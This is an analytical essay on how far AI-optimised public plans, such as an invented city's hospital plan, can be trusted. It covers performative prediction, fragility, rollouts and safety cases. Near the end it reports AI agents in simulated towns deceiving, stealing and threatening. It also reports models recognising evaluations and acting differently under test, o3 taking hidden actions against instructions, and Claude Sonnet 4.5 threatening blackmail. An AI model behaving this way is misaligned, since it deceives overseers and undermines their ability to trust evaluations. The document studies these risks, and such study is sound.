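Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, described this problem mathematically for machine learning. They call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome. If a bank predicts that a customer will probably default and therefore charges a high interest rate, the rate makes default more likely. Predictions can also defeat themselves. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, give the example of a navigation app that recommends a small country road to drivers leaving a concert because an accident has partly blocked the main road. So many drivers follow the advice that the country road jams.

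In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed source. Here, each model *θ* has its own source *D*(*θ*), which is the distribution of data that people generate while that model is in use. Write *R*(*a*, *b*) for the average error of model *b* on data from *D*(*a*). A model *s* is performatively stable if

*R*(*s*, *s*) ≤ *R*(*s*, *b*) for every model *b*,

so nobody could reduce the error by training a different model on the data that *s* produces. A model *o* is performatively optimal if

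*R*(*o*, *o*) ≤ *R*(*b*, *b*) for every model *b*,

where each model faces the data that it produces itself. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that neither property implies the other in general, and that optimality is much harder to confirm. To check that a model is stable, developers need only the data from using that model. To check that it is optimal, they would have to know how people would respond to every alternative.

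In practice, developers put a model into use, collect the new data, train the model that does best on those data, and repeat. If this retraining converges, it converges to a stable model.

### A worked example of retraining

Suppose a hospital resets its number of beds every year, and its score is highest when beds match patients. It now has ten more patients than beds. Every extra bed shortens the waiting time, which attracts *e* more patients. If the hospital has *x* more beds than today, the best setting for next year is therefore

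10 + *e* × *x*.

With *e* = 0.5 and a first setting of 10, the later settings are 15, 17.5, 18.75 and so on, and the gap to 20 halves every year. At 20, there are exactly enough extra beds for the ten patients who lacked them and the ten attracted by the shorter waits. If a bad winter pushed the setting up to 24, it would fall to 22 the next year and 21 the year after.

With *e* = 1.2, beds match patients only at −50, or fifty fewer beds than today. The long waits then drive away sixty patients, enough to cancel both the original shortage and the lost beds. The mismatch is zero, so −50 is the optimum, and it also satisfies the definition of a performatively stable point. But if the planners start at −49, the next settings are −48.8, −48.56 and −48.27. If they start at −51, the settings fall. Either way, the distance from −50 grows by a fifth every year.

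A setting can therefore be "stable" by Perdomo and colleagues' definition even if small errors grow. Retraining leaves a setting of exactly −50 unchanged, but a city that starts one bed away from it moves further away each time it tries to correct the error.

Their main theorem states when retraining is sure to converge. It uses three numbers:

- *ε* limits how far the data can shift when the model's settings change by one unit.
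- *β* limits how fast the slope of the error can change as the data or the settings change.
- *γ* is the least amount by which the error curves upwards around its lowest point.

If *ε* < *γ*/*β*, retraining converges to a single stable point wherever it starts, because each round multiplies the remaining distance to that point by at most *εβ*/*γ*. In the hospital example, if the error is the square of the mismatch, *β* and *γ* are equal, so the condition is that *e* is less than 1.

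The curvature of the error matters as much as the strength of people's response. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the error is linear, so *γ* is zero. The best setting is then always at one end of the permitted range, and retraining jumps between the two ends forever, however weakly people respond. Linear objectives are common in planning, and their optima lie at corners of the feasible region, so a small reaction from the public could move the optimum to a very different corner. In other cases, no stable point exists. For example, if the outcome is always 0 when the forecast is at least one half, and 1 when it is lower, the retrained forecasts alternate between 1 and 0.

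Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a bank, using the records of 18,357 people. The simulated customers could alter three of ten facts, such as their number of open credit lines, to get a better score. Retraining settled within a few rounds when these facts were hard to change, but never settled when they were easy to change. The customers followed a formula, so the experiment cannot show how strongly real borrowers would react.

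### Calming the feedback

Designers can sometimes make retraining converge by holding the model back. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies models of the same form as the hospital example, with a fixed part and a part that depends on the current setting. He adds a penalty of size *δ* on large settings, which changes the rule to

(10 + *e* × *x*) / (1 + *δ*).

This converges whenever the absolute value of *e* is less than 1 + *δ*. With *e* = 1.2 and *δ* = 1, the number of extra beds approaches 12.5 from any starting value. The penalty makes that number predictable, but 12.5 is not a good answer to the original problem, because a hospital with 12.5 extra beds would have 25 extra patients and no beds for half of them.

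Hardt also shows that designers can measure the feedback from three settings in a row. In the example with *e* = 0.5, the setting rose by 5 and then by 2.5. The ratio of the second step to the first is 0.5, which equals *e*, so the planners could have gone straight to 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20. This works only if people respond the same way from year to year. If their habits drift while the hospital is adjusting, the ratio reflects both the drift and the feedback.

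### What a stable model may do to people

A stable model can be accurate and still bad for the people it describes. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the optimum differs from the stable point, and their example can be applied to an invented bank with two groups of borrowers. If the bank forecast a 50% risk for everybody, 70% of one group and 30% of the other would default. For each percentage point that a group's forecast rises or falls from 50%, its default rate rises or falls by a fifth of a point. The stable forecasts are 75% and 25%, and they are exactly right because those shares then default.

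The optimal forecasts are about an 83% chance of default for the risky group and 17% for the safe group. These are exaggerated, since 77% and 23% then default, but the average squared error still falls from 0.188 to 0.183 because the exaggeration makes the borrowers easier to predict. Nearly two more people in every hundred default in the risky group, and as many fewer in the safe group. This can happen without anyone at the bank intending it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together under further conditions, but both are defined by the bank's prediction error, which does not include the harm default does to families.

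A prediction of harm can be wrong because people acted on it and prevented the harm. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which students may not graduate and give them extra help. If the help works, many of the predictions turn out to be false. A district that retrained its model on those results without recording who had received help might conclude that such students were never at risk and stop helping them.

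Stability may also be easy to reach. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of learning methods converges to performative stability no matter how people respond. These are methods whose average error eventually becomes no worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Where no single model is stable, as with the alternating forecasts, the result can hold only on average. If the company told the council that its system had become stable, that would be little evidence that residents were better off.

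### Robust yet fragile designs

A plan can also fail because of events that nobody expected. In *Complexity and robustness* (2002), the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle use the term "robust yet fragile" for systems that cope very well with expected shocks but can be especially vulnerable to unexpected ones.

*Highly Optimized Tolerance*, by Carlson and Doyle, uses a forest on a square grid as its main example. A spark lands somewhere, and if it hits a tree, the fire spreads to every tree connected to it. The designer knows where sparks usually land and wants as many trees as possible to survive on average. A program that added trees one at a time, always in the best remaining place, produced dense forests in which more than 90% of the grid still held trees after a fire. It left firebreaks close together where sparks were likely and far apart where they were rare.

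A smaller forest has 36 trees in the west and 36 in the east, and the forester can divide it into twelve patches. Nine sparks in ten land in the west. The best division is nine western patches of 4 trees and three eastern patches of 12. The average fire then burns 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 12 = 4.8 trees, compared with 6 if all the patches were the same size. But if the weather changes and nine sparks in ten land in the east, the average loss rises to 11.2 trees, while it would still be 6 in the evenly divided forest.

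Carlson and Doyle found that their optimised forests were also extremely sensitive to design mistakes. A single tree in a firebreak lets the fire through, whereas one extra tree in a randomly planted forest makes almost no difference. They stress that the model does not describe forestry realistically, but they see the same pattern in power grids and computer networks. *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives mathematical evidence that, in a related class of networks, designers cannot maximise robustness and performance at once.

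An empty hospital bed serves the same purpose as an extra firebreak. Suppose a city could gain 20 healthy years of life annually by spending a reserve ward's budget elsewhere, while the ward would save 1,000 healthy years in an epidemic. The ward is worth keeping if epidemics come more often than once in fifty years on average. If they come once in twenty-five years, it saves twice as many healthy years as the money would elsewhere. But even at that rate, there is a two in three chance that ten years of records contain no epidemic. If they contain none, a simulation built from them would give the ward no value, and the optimiser would close it.

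Planners can protect a system against particular shocks, but the protection may fail in new ways. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, argue that much of the complexity in complex systems comes from mechanisms that make them robust, and that this complexity can create fragility. For example, software that diverts ambulances from full hospitals would help on most busy nights, but if it failed, it could send every ambulance to the wrong place.

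### Coordinating parts and reusing them

Close coordination has benefits. Suppose two roads lead away from the concert. One always takes 60 minutes. The other takes 60 minutes if everybody uses it, and proportionally less if fewer people do. Drivers who choose for themselves will all take the second road, since it is never slower, and the average journey will be 60 minutes. If someone sent half of them down each road, the average would be 45 minutes. Game theorists use the term "price of anarchy" for the loss from leaving people uncoordinated.

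*Frontiers in Collective Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) reports a talk in which the sociologist Jacob Foster suggested that reducing this price may have a drawback. Parts that specialise in one task are easier to coordinate on that task, but they may be harder to use for anything else. It may therefore be worth accepting some disorder to keep the parts flexible.

The company's plan might train each nurse for one department at one site and fit shifts together to the minute, which would save time every day. But if a flood closed that site, the nurses could not simply start work at another hospital. Nurses with broader training would be slower in normal weeks but far more useful after a flood. Foster offered this tradeoff as a conjecture, and it will not hold everywhere. Standard equipment, for example, makes hospitals easier to coordinate and their staff easier to move.

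### The case against one objective for society

Some people extend this argument from single plans to whole societies. They hold that nobody should optimise a whole society under one objective, however good it looks, because people with different aims and local knowledge find mistakes that a single measure would miss.

Friedrich Hayek made an early version of this argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much of the knowledge an economy depends on is about particular times and places, such as which machine is idle or which ship has room for more cargo. No central planner can collect all of it, but prices let people act on it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and firms use less of it, without having to know why it is scarce.

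In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott described how German foresters, planning for timber alone, replaced mixed woods with straight rows of a single species. The first generation of trees grew very well, but later ones did badly because the foresters had cleared away much of what kept the soil fertile. Villagers immediately lost a source of food, medicine and grazing, but the foresters' figures did not include this loss.

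Takahashi (2026) restates the idea in terms of AI in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*. People have limited attention and memory, so those who see the same events pick out different things as worth estimating. One person looking at the hospital plan thinks about ambulance times, and another about whether her mother will see a familiar doctor. Takahashi calls this diversity "distributed error detection" and thinks AI should help people understand each other's concerns instead of acting as a "sovereign optimizer". His paper is a theoretical proposal, and he does not claim that every point of view is equally correct.

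Suppose five groups look at a plan, and each has a 30% chance of noticing a certain fault. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one group notices it is 83%. But if all five judge the plan by the same table of healthy years, they may miss it together, and the chance falls back towards 30%.

Some experimental evidence supports keeping judgements apart. Millhouse and colleagues summarise work by James Marshall in which small, simple robots had to find the best of several sites. The robots found it, and kept up when the best site changed, if they could exchange information only with robots they met, but they were much less likely to be right when they could all communicate at once. This may not apply to people, and Marshall also noted that pairs of people decide better when they tell each other how confident they are. Still, the result counts against assuming that more sharing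 always improves a group's judgement.

A defender of central optimisation can reply to Hayek that an AI system could follow every ambulance and bed, and so collect much more local knowledge than any planning office of his day. But some local knowledge does not exist until somebody tries something. The Lucas critique also applies to the people who supply the system's data, as well as to patients, because they may change what they report once they know that it affects their budget.

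### Asking an optimiser to keep some slack

One reply is that an AI system should be compared with the optimisers society already has, rather than with an ideal society in which nobody optimises anything. Companies maximise profit, agencies work to targets and platforms compete for attention, often with bad results. LaCroix and Bengio (2020) argue in *Learning from Learning Machines* that a corporation's most profitable course tends to lie at the edge of the law. If a corporation could earn more without a regulation, that regulation must be limiting its profit, and they take corporate lobbying as evidence that this is common. When a corporation operates this close to the legal limit, a small disturbance or a badly written rule can lead to serious harm.

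Designers could also ask the system for slack and diversity. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, tried something similar with the forest by changing the objective so that very large fires counted more than in proportion to their size. On a 128 × 128 grid, the average yield fell only from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 with a still more cautious objective, and fires that destroyed the whole forest no longer occurred. They expected such forests to cope better with design errors and changes in the pattern of sparks, but did not test this. They also warn that the loss from caution could be larger in other models.

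Optimisation does not have to remove reserves. The council could require every hospital to keep 8% of its beds empty, and the optimiser would find the best plan that did so. But somebody has to choose the form and amount of slack, and the optimiser will provide it in the cheapest way the rule allows. It might provide empty beds without any nurses to staff them. A rule that the city must have five independent suppliers might produce five companies that all depend on the same software.

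LaCroix and Bengio suggest giving corporations broad principles, which people interpret case by case, instead of relying on precise rules alone. They argue by analogy with neural networks, which do better than hand-written rules at tasks people find hard to describe. Broad principles would make it harder for corporations to meet the wording of a requirement while defeating its purpose, but they also make decisions less predictable.

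The existence of bad optimisers is not a strong reason to put everything under one good one. Today's companies, unions, regulators and newspapers have different aims, and each has reasons to expose the others' failures. An AI system that maximised one objective for all of them could remove those reasons even if every organisation stayed in place. A city might still use such a system for its hospitals, since their aim is fairly clear and other cities run their hospitals differently.

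### Repairing a plan that nobody understands

Any plan may need changing after a few years, but an opaque one is harder to change because nobody knows which part to alter. Suppose the city closes the ring road for two years of repairs. If the stroke unit is beside the road because ambulances can get there quickly, the planners should move it. If it is there to keep stroke patients away from a crowded central hospital, they should probably leave it there.

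They could try reversing the plan's unusual features. With twenty such features, there are 20 single reversals, 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. They might learn little from single reversals, since the stroke unit and the split maternity care may work only in combination. A simulation could test all of these in an afternoon, but it would reflect how patients behaved when the road was open.

The council can also have the company rerun the optimiser with new data, much as Thompson repaired his circuit after moving it to another part of the chip. This doesn't require understanding the old plan, so an opaque solution can sometimes be adapted. But the new plan may differ from the old one in a hundred places, and staff who moved house for the old plan will not want to move again. The council could limit the new plan to five changes, but people would then gain fewer healthy years than under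 a plan without that limit. The council would also have to wait for the city to collect records of how people behave without the road before rerunning the optimiser.

An opaque plan is also hard to adapt when people's aims change. Suppose residents decide that continuity of care matters more than they had thought. Planners who know the purpose of each part of the plan can see which parts served the old priority. If the plan is opaque, they have to search for a new one from the beginning. Understanding a plan does not guarantee that anyone will act on what they understand. The liver scheme kept its five-year limit despite early objections.

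Somebody also has to notice when the plan needs to be reviewed. A planner who knows that the stroke unit depends on fast ambulance journeys will review the plan on the day the road closes. If nobody knows this, the first sign of trouble may be a rise in deaths several months later.

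## What evidence would justify using such a solution

Whether the company's plan is safe to use depends on several claims, and evidence for one may not support the others. The plan could deliver all 4,100 healthy years and still seriously harm one district. It could also serve every district well at first, then fail when the midwives resign.

| Claim | Evidence that could support it | What that evidence cannot show |
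|---|---|---|
| The plan meets its objective | A certificate, a track record, tests on new cases, a second simulation built from other records | Whether the objective is the right one |
| Nothing important was left out | Interviews with patients and staff, measurements of goods outside the score, a search for absurd plans that score well | Harms that nobody thought to look for |
| No group bears an unacceptable loss | Gains and losses by district, age and illness | How large a loss is acceptable, or what happens to groups too small to measure |
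| The plan survives people's reactions | A staged rollout, followed for several years | Reactions that begin only at full scale, or later |
| The council can undo it | A rehearsal of the return to the old arrangement | Any way to reverse harm that people have already suffered |

Companies usually have more evidence that a plan meets its objective than evidence about its other effects, because they had to measure the objective to run the optimiser. There was good evidence that fewer patients died waiting for a liver in the first two years of the UK's allocation scheme, but this did not show how the scheme treated younger patients. Likewise, evidence that a system has become performatively stable, meaning that retraining it on the data it influences no longer changes it, does not show that people are better off.

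The council needs less evidence on other questions before it starts if it can easily undo the plan. If it could restore the old arrangement within a week, it could start with modest evidence and learn more by using the plan. But it needs most of its evidence before the vote if it has to sell the southern hospital first.

### Testing and the rule of three

Suppose a team tries a new ambulance-dispatch program on 3,000 emergency calls and it never fails. As in the example of the twenty cities, the chance of *n* calls without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the failure rate. For small *p*, this chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the 3,000 calls are independent, the team can have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

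The 95% means that if the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, 3,000 calls without a failure would occur at most about 5% of the time. The probability that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000 also depends on what people knew beforehand, so it is not necessarily 95%. A single failure in the 3,000 calls would raise the limit to about 1 in 630.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the same calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show at 95% confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

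The rule also requires the trials to be independent. If the 3,000 calls came from 30 nights with 100 calls each, one snowstorm could cause many failures at once. The usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the correlation within it. If *ρ* is 0.1, the 3,000 calls count as about 275 independent calls, and the limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 90.

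A society-wide deployment is a single trial and, by the same reasoning, one success cannot rule out a failure rate of 95%. The city would see hundreds of thousands of patients under the plan, and their results would show quite precisely how well it was working. But those results would all depend on the same sites, staff and simulation errors, so together they would test only one plan.

### Simulated taxpayers and real players

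The city cannot adopt its plan 3,000 times, but it can run a simulation in which residents react to the plan. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) describes such a simulation for income tax. Four simulated workers with different skills gathered wood and stone, traded, and built houses for money. Each learned by trial and error to do as well as possible for itself. A planner also learned as it set the tax rates for seven income brackets, trying to maximise equality multiplied by productivity.

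The planner's taxes scored 16% higher than the best alternative, a formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez. Compared with no tax, they raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%. The planner's rates still did well when workers learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes.

The researchers then paid Americans recruited online to play a similar game in groups of four. With human players, an AI-designed tax schedule did about as well as the Saez formula on equality multiplied by productivity, and better on a measure that gave poorer players more weight. The players also blocked one another from resources and trapped one another in corners, which the simulated workers had not learned to do.

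The 16% advantage did not reappear, but the experiment cannot show that human behaviour was the reason. The researchers switched off trading because they could not make it easy enough for people to use, and divided the bracket thresholds by three because people earned less. They also chose a fixed schedule that, in simulation, was only competitive with the Saez formula. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), a second paper on the project, reports that the method finds the best tax in simple economies where theory gives the answer. A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), describes its work as a proof of concept and does not endorse its simulated policies for real policymaking.

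Later researchers got better results by training simulated players to imitate people, including their mistakes. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), a system learned to share out money to win the simulated players' votes. New human players then preferred its policy to well-known alternatives (DeepMind, 2022).

*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) applied the same approach to a common pool of money. In each round, a planner divides the pool among four players, who choose how much to keep and how much to return. Returned money grows, but if players keep too much, the pool runs out. The study tested four rules on 640 people, with 40 groups under each rule. When everyone received an equal share, only 5% of groups still had all four players at the end. When shares depended on what players had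 returned, no group did, because players who returned nothing in one round never received anything again.

The AI planner gave less to players who kept too much, but soon gave them another chance. It produced about 150% more surplus than the best hand-made rule, with less inequality than the rule based on past returns. Simulations of the players had also closely predicted the results for real people, under both the new rule and the old ones. The team then studied the planner's behavior and wrote a simple, explainable rule that performed about as well and was more popular with players.

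This is good evidence that a simulation can predict how people respond to an unfamiliar rule, at least in a game with four players and small payments. In simulation, games under the AI's rule lasted 271 rounds on average, but the people in the first experiment stopped at 40. Hospital patients also have options that the players lacked, such as moving house or voting out the council.

### Emergence World

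A newer kind of simulation uses language models that talk, plan and remember instead of specially trained players. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put ten AI agents in each of five copies of a town. Four of the towns used a single model each: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini. The fifth used all four models. The runs were planned to last 15 days.

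Each town had more than 40 places, including a library and a police station, and agents had over 120 tools for moving, talking, planning and voting. Agents had to keep earning energy to survive. A new law needed 70% approval and could change the rules, move resources or remove an agent. Punching, stealing and arson were illegal, but agents had tools for all three.

The researchers used written criteria to classify the outcomes. *Stable deliberative governance* meant that agents kept voting throughout the run and made lasting additions to their rules, with few or no violations and all agents alive at the end. *Collapse* meant that fewer than half the original agents were still operating before the run ended. The crime counts below come from Emergence AI's own post, *EMERGENCE WORLD*.

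| Town | Crimes | Alive at the end | Researchers' label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 10 of 10 | Stable deliberative governance |
| Grok | 183 | 0 of 10, after about four days | Collapse |
| Gemini | 683 | 10 of 10 | Shared hallucination with sustained conflict |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 of 10, within seven days | Dysfunction without governance |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 of 10 | High-complexity mixed dynamics |

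Three of the five towns meet the definition of collapse, although only one has that label. The GPT-5-mini town is labelled "dysfunction without governance", which requires an intact population, but all its agents died because they neglected to keep themselves alive. The researchers assigned these labels themselves, choosing whichever fitted best. The crime figures are uncertain too, since the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 crimes in the mixed town, while the total in the company's post is 352.

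The Claude town's success also depends on what one counts. Its agents voted for proposals 98% of the time, and the researchers regard anything above 85% as rubber-stamping. The town had no crimes but the most confirmed deception of any town, which a council that looked only at crime figures would have missed. In 18 cases, an agent begged for credits, claiming to have none when the town's records showed it had some.

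Akkil and colleagues also argue that an agent's safety depends on which other agents it lives among. Claude agents committed no crimes in a town of their own, but three in a town shared with other models. One Claude agent committed all three, threatening and robbing a Gemini agent that had twice burned down its home. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived among themselves and 0.4% in the mixed town. These differences may reflect what the agents learned from their neighbours, or just what their neighbours did to them.

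The team reports running each configuration "several times" but doesn't say how many, and it published one representative run of each. It describes the broad outcomes as consistent between runs but makes no statistical claims about which model is better. The headline of *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) nevertheless called Claude the safest. The team chose all four models partly for their low cost, so the companies' best models might have behaved differently.

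The researchers work for Emergence AI, which has a commercial interest in the conclusion. In its post, the company argues that future autonomous systems will need "formally verified safety architectures", meaning software limits that mathematicians or programs have proved to hold. Emergence AI's *Building verified autonomy for mission-critical enterprise systems* offers businesses "formally verified, risk-managed agent networks". Two of the paper's six authors are co-founders, according to Emergence AI's *Building the verified control layer enterprise infrastructure depends on*. These ties don't make the results wrong, and the team released its prompts and logs for others to check. But none of the five towns had such an architecture, so the results cannot show that one would have helped.

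### A fishery whose members write the laws

A September study, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), has more runs and a simpler question. It puts five AI agents in charge of a shared fishery for up to twelve rounds. Each agent needs seven units of fish a round, so the group needs 35. The fish left after each round double, up to the lake's capacity. At a capacity of 100, the agents can take 50 units a round forever. In the harshest version, capacity falls to 56, so the lake can sustainably supply only 28 of the 35 units the group needs each round.

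In half the runs, the agents could also write laws as short computer programs. A checker tested each proposed law and showed voters its immediate effects, and a majority could then enact it. Rehm, who works at Meta, did 40 runs in each condition, five with each of eight models.

When fish were plentiful, nobody starved in 75% of runs with lawmaking, compared with 52.5% of runs without it. This is weak evidence that lawmaking helped, because the difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for making six comparisons. In a middle version with just enough fish, nobody starved in 5% of runs, with or without lawmaking. In the harshest version, nobody starved in one run (2.5%) with lawmaking and in none without it.

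The agents tried to adapt their institutions, often by proposing to expel members to save the rest, but only 1.6% of those laws passed when the preview named who would go. In the harshest version, letting the models reason at length and giving the community a reserve of 100 units at the start each raised the success rate to 27.5%. But Rehm counts a run as a success if nobody starves, even if the group has expelled people, so these equal rates don't show how many members remained. All eleven successes with longer reasoning ended with a smaller group, whereas ten of the eleven with a reserve kept all five members.

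Rehm also varied how one expulsion law from a run worked and what voters saw. The law passed 8% of the time when it took effect at once and the preview named the victim, and 55% of the time when the expulsion waited for a future crisis. Two-thirds of voters' written reasons for the delayed version mentioned the expulsion, so they had usually noticed it. In another test, agents facing severe scarcity accepted their own expulsion 91% of the time after a sentence about duty to the community, but 2.5% of the time after one about self-interest.

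### Why AI societies are weak evidence about human ones

Emergence World's five towns had the same rules and starting conditions, but their outcomes ranged from unbroken peace to extinction in four days. Anyone using such a town to predict human behaviour would first need a reason to choose one model over the others, and the results don't provide one. The same problem arises within a single model. In Rehm's results, one sentence changed a vote so much that the outcome may depend on how the experimenter worded the instructions.

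Agents running on the same model also share its habits and blind spots. Ten copies of GPT-5-mini all failed to look after themselves, whereas in a human town somebody would have noticed that people were starving. Language models learn from what people write, which is an uneven record of what people do. They also have no bodies or children, both of which may affect a midwife's decision to resign.

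A simulation's match to known patterns is only weak evidence that its results can be trusted. *AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a public online society with tens of thousands of agents. Its markets had occasional extreme price changes, as real ones do, and its better-educated agents were richer. But the designers required education for some occupations, so the link between education and wealth partly reflects their rules. Even a close match to today's economy would not show that the agents would respond to a new policy as people would. Fan and colleagues note that reviews of such simulations identify validation as the central unsolved problem.

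Koster's simulated players are better evidence because the team compared their behaviour with that of new people under a new rule. The company could similarly use its simulation to predict how residents will respond to a small change, such as moving one clinic, and publish the prediction before the move. AI towns are more useful for learning about AI agents. If the plan used AI agents from several companies to book beds and send ambulances, a long trial with all of them together might reveal conflicts that testing each one separately would miss.

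### Introducing the plan in stages

A staged rollout starts the plan in part of the city and keeps the old arrangement elsewhere for comparison. Ideally, a lottery decides which districts go first, so that eager or wealthy districts do not all start early. Mexico's government did this with Progresa, which paid poor families whose children attended school and clinics. Of the 506 villages in the study, 320 chosen at random started in 1998, and the other 186 started about a year and a half later.

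Suppose deaths per 1,000 emergency patients fall from 30 to 27 in the districts that start first, and from 30 to 29 in those that wait. A mild winter might explain a fall of one everywhere, so the best estimate is that the plan prevents two deaths per 1,000 patients.

That average could hide a serious loss. If a tenth of the patients live in the south and their death rate rises by 7 per 1,000, while everyone else's falls by 3, the average still falls by 2. The council should therefore publish results by district, age and illness, and name the groups in advance. With twenty groups and no real effects, there is a 64% chance that at least one shows a "significant" result by luck. The report of ISIS-2, a large heart-attack trial published in 1988, illustrated this by dividing patients by star sign. Aspirin saved many lives overall but appeared to do slight harm to patients born under Gemini or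 Libra.

In small groups, by contrast, a real rise in deaths can be impossible to distinguish from chance. Among 300 emergency patients, for example, a rise of 7 per 1,000 means about two extra deaths. The rollout may therefore provide the least evidence about the people most at risk of a hidden loss, and the council may have to investigate individual cases.

The council should also write down beforehand which results will stop the rollout. Otherwise, councillors who support the plan can always ask for another month. Written rules also protect against stopping too readily. At the usual threshold, a team that checks the results once has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but checking five times raises it to about 14%. Statisticians allow for this by requiring stronger evidence at early checks. The council might still reasonably require less evidence to stop the plan than to extend it.

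Trying to reverse a change can make things worse. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital put new software on seven of its eight servers, and an obsolete program on the eighth began sending many unintended orders. Engineers removed the new software from the other seven, which started the obsolete program there too. The firm lost over $460 million from about 45 minutes of trading. The council could keep the southern building and practise reversing its own change by reopening the emergency department for a weekend. This costs money, and the optimiser will treat it as waste unless the objective gives it some value.

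People outside the company and the council should check the results, and it matters who pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes a test of this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

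Even a well-run rollout can give misleading results. In a trial in France, Bruno Crépon and colleagues (2013) found that some of the jobs gained by young jobseekers who received help came at the expense of others in the same area. Simply comparing the two groups would have counted that harm as a benefit. Similarly, in the invented city, ambulances diverted to new sites might be late for patients in the districts still waiting for the rollout.

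Some effects appear only at full scale. A trial in Tennessee in the 1980s found that smaller classes helped young children. But when California reduced class sizes statewide in 1996, schools had to hire many inexperienced teachers at once, which offset some of the benefit. The council could also find that the stroke unit and the split maternity care work only together, so no district can try the plan on its own. It could then use other cities as the comparison, but it would lose the advantage of a lottery.

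### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that something is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Its writers divide the main claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Each operator had to show how it had identified and controlled the dangers of its own platform, instead of only following general rules.

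Joshua Clymer and colleagues applied the idea to advanced AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). They describe four kinds of argument: that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the system would behave well even if it could cause one, and that credible AI advisers judge it safe. A company whose system only writes hospital plans can rely largely on the system's inability to cause a catastrophe and on the council's power to refuse the plans. If the system runs the hospitals from day to day, the company needs much more evidence about how the system behaves.

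For the council, the main advantage of a safety case is that it makes assumptions visible. The company would have to state that southern residents will call an ambulance as promptly as before, and say how it knows. A nurse who doesn't understand how the optimiser works could still dispute that claim.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. One example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway. A second team, paid to write the strongest case against using the AI's solution, would partly correct for this bias.

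Uncertainty also adds up across claims. If each of the five claims in the table has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true could be as low as 75%. If the claims were independent, it would be about 77%. A council would need to be 99% sure of each claim to be 95% sure that all five are true, however the claims are related.

Opacity also makes a safety case harder to build. Engineers usually build one by asking what each part does and how it could fail, which they cannot fully do for a plan that nobody can explain. But they can still ask what happens if the ring road closes, a generator fails or a third of the midwives resign. Those questions are about the hospitals, so people can answer many of them without knowing why the plan scores well.

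### Systems that can recognise a test

Anyone relying on these tests assumes that what they tested will behave the same way afterwards. An AI system that goes on dispatching ambulances and assigning beds might recognise a test and act differently during it. The written plan cannot do this, although nurses may work harder while evaluators are watching.

A system does not need much intelligence to behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The deception was discovered after researchers measured emissions during ordinary driving.

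In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. The best model rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test in 83% of pairs, compared with 92% for people. Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take hidden actions against its instructions, and the rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often reasoned that it was in a test, and the researchers found that this reasoning made hidden actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use. The same doubt applies to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes threatened blackmail once Anthropic had suppressed its awareness of the test.

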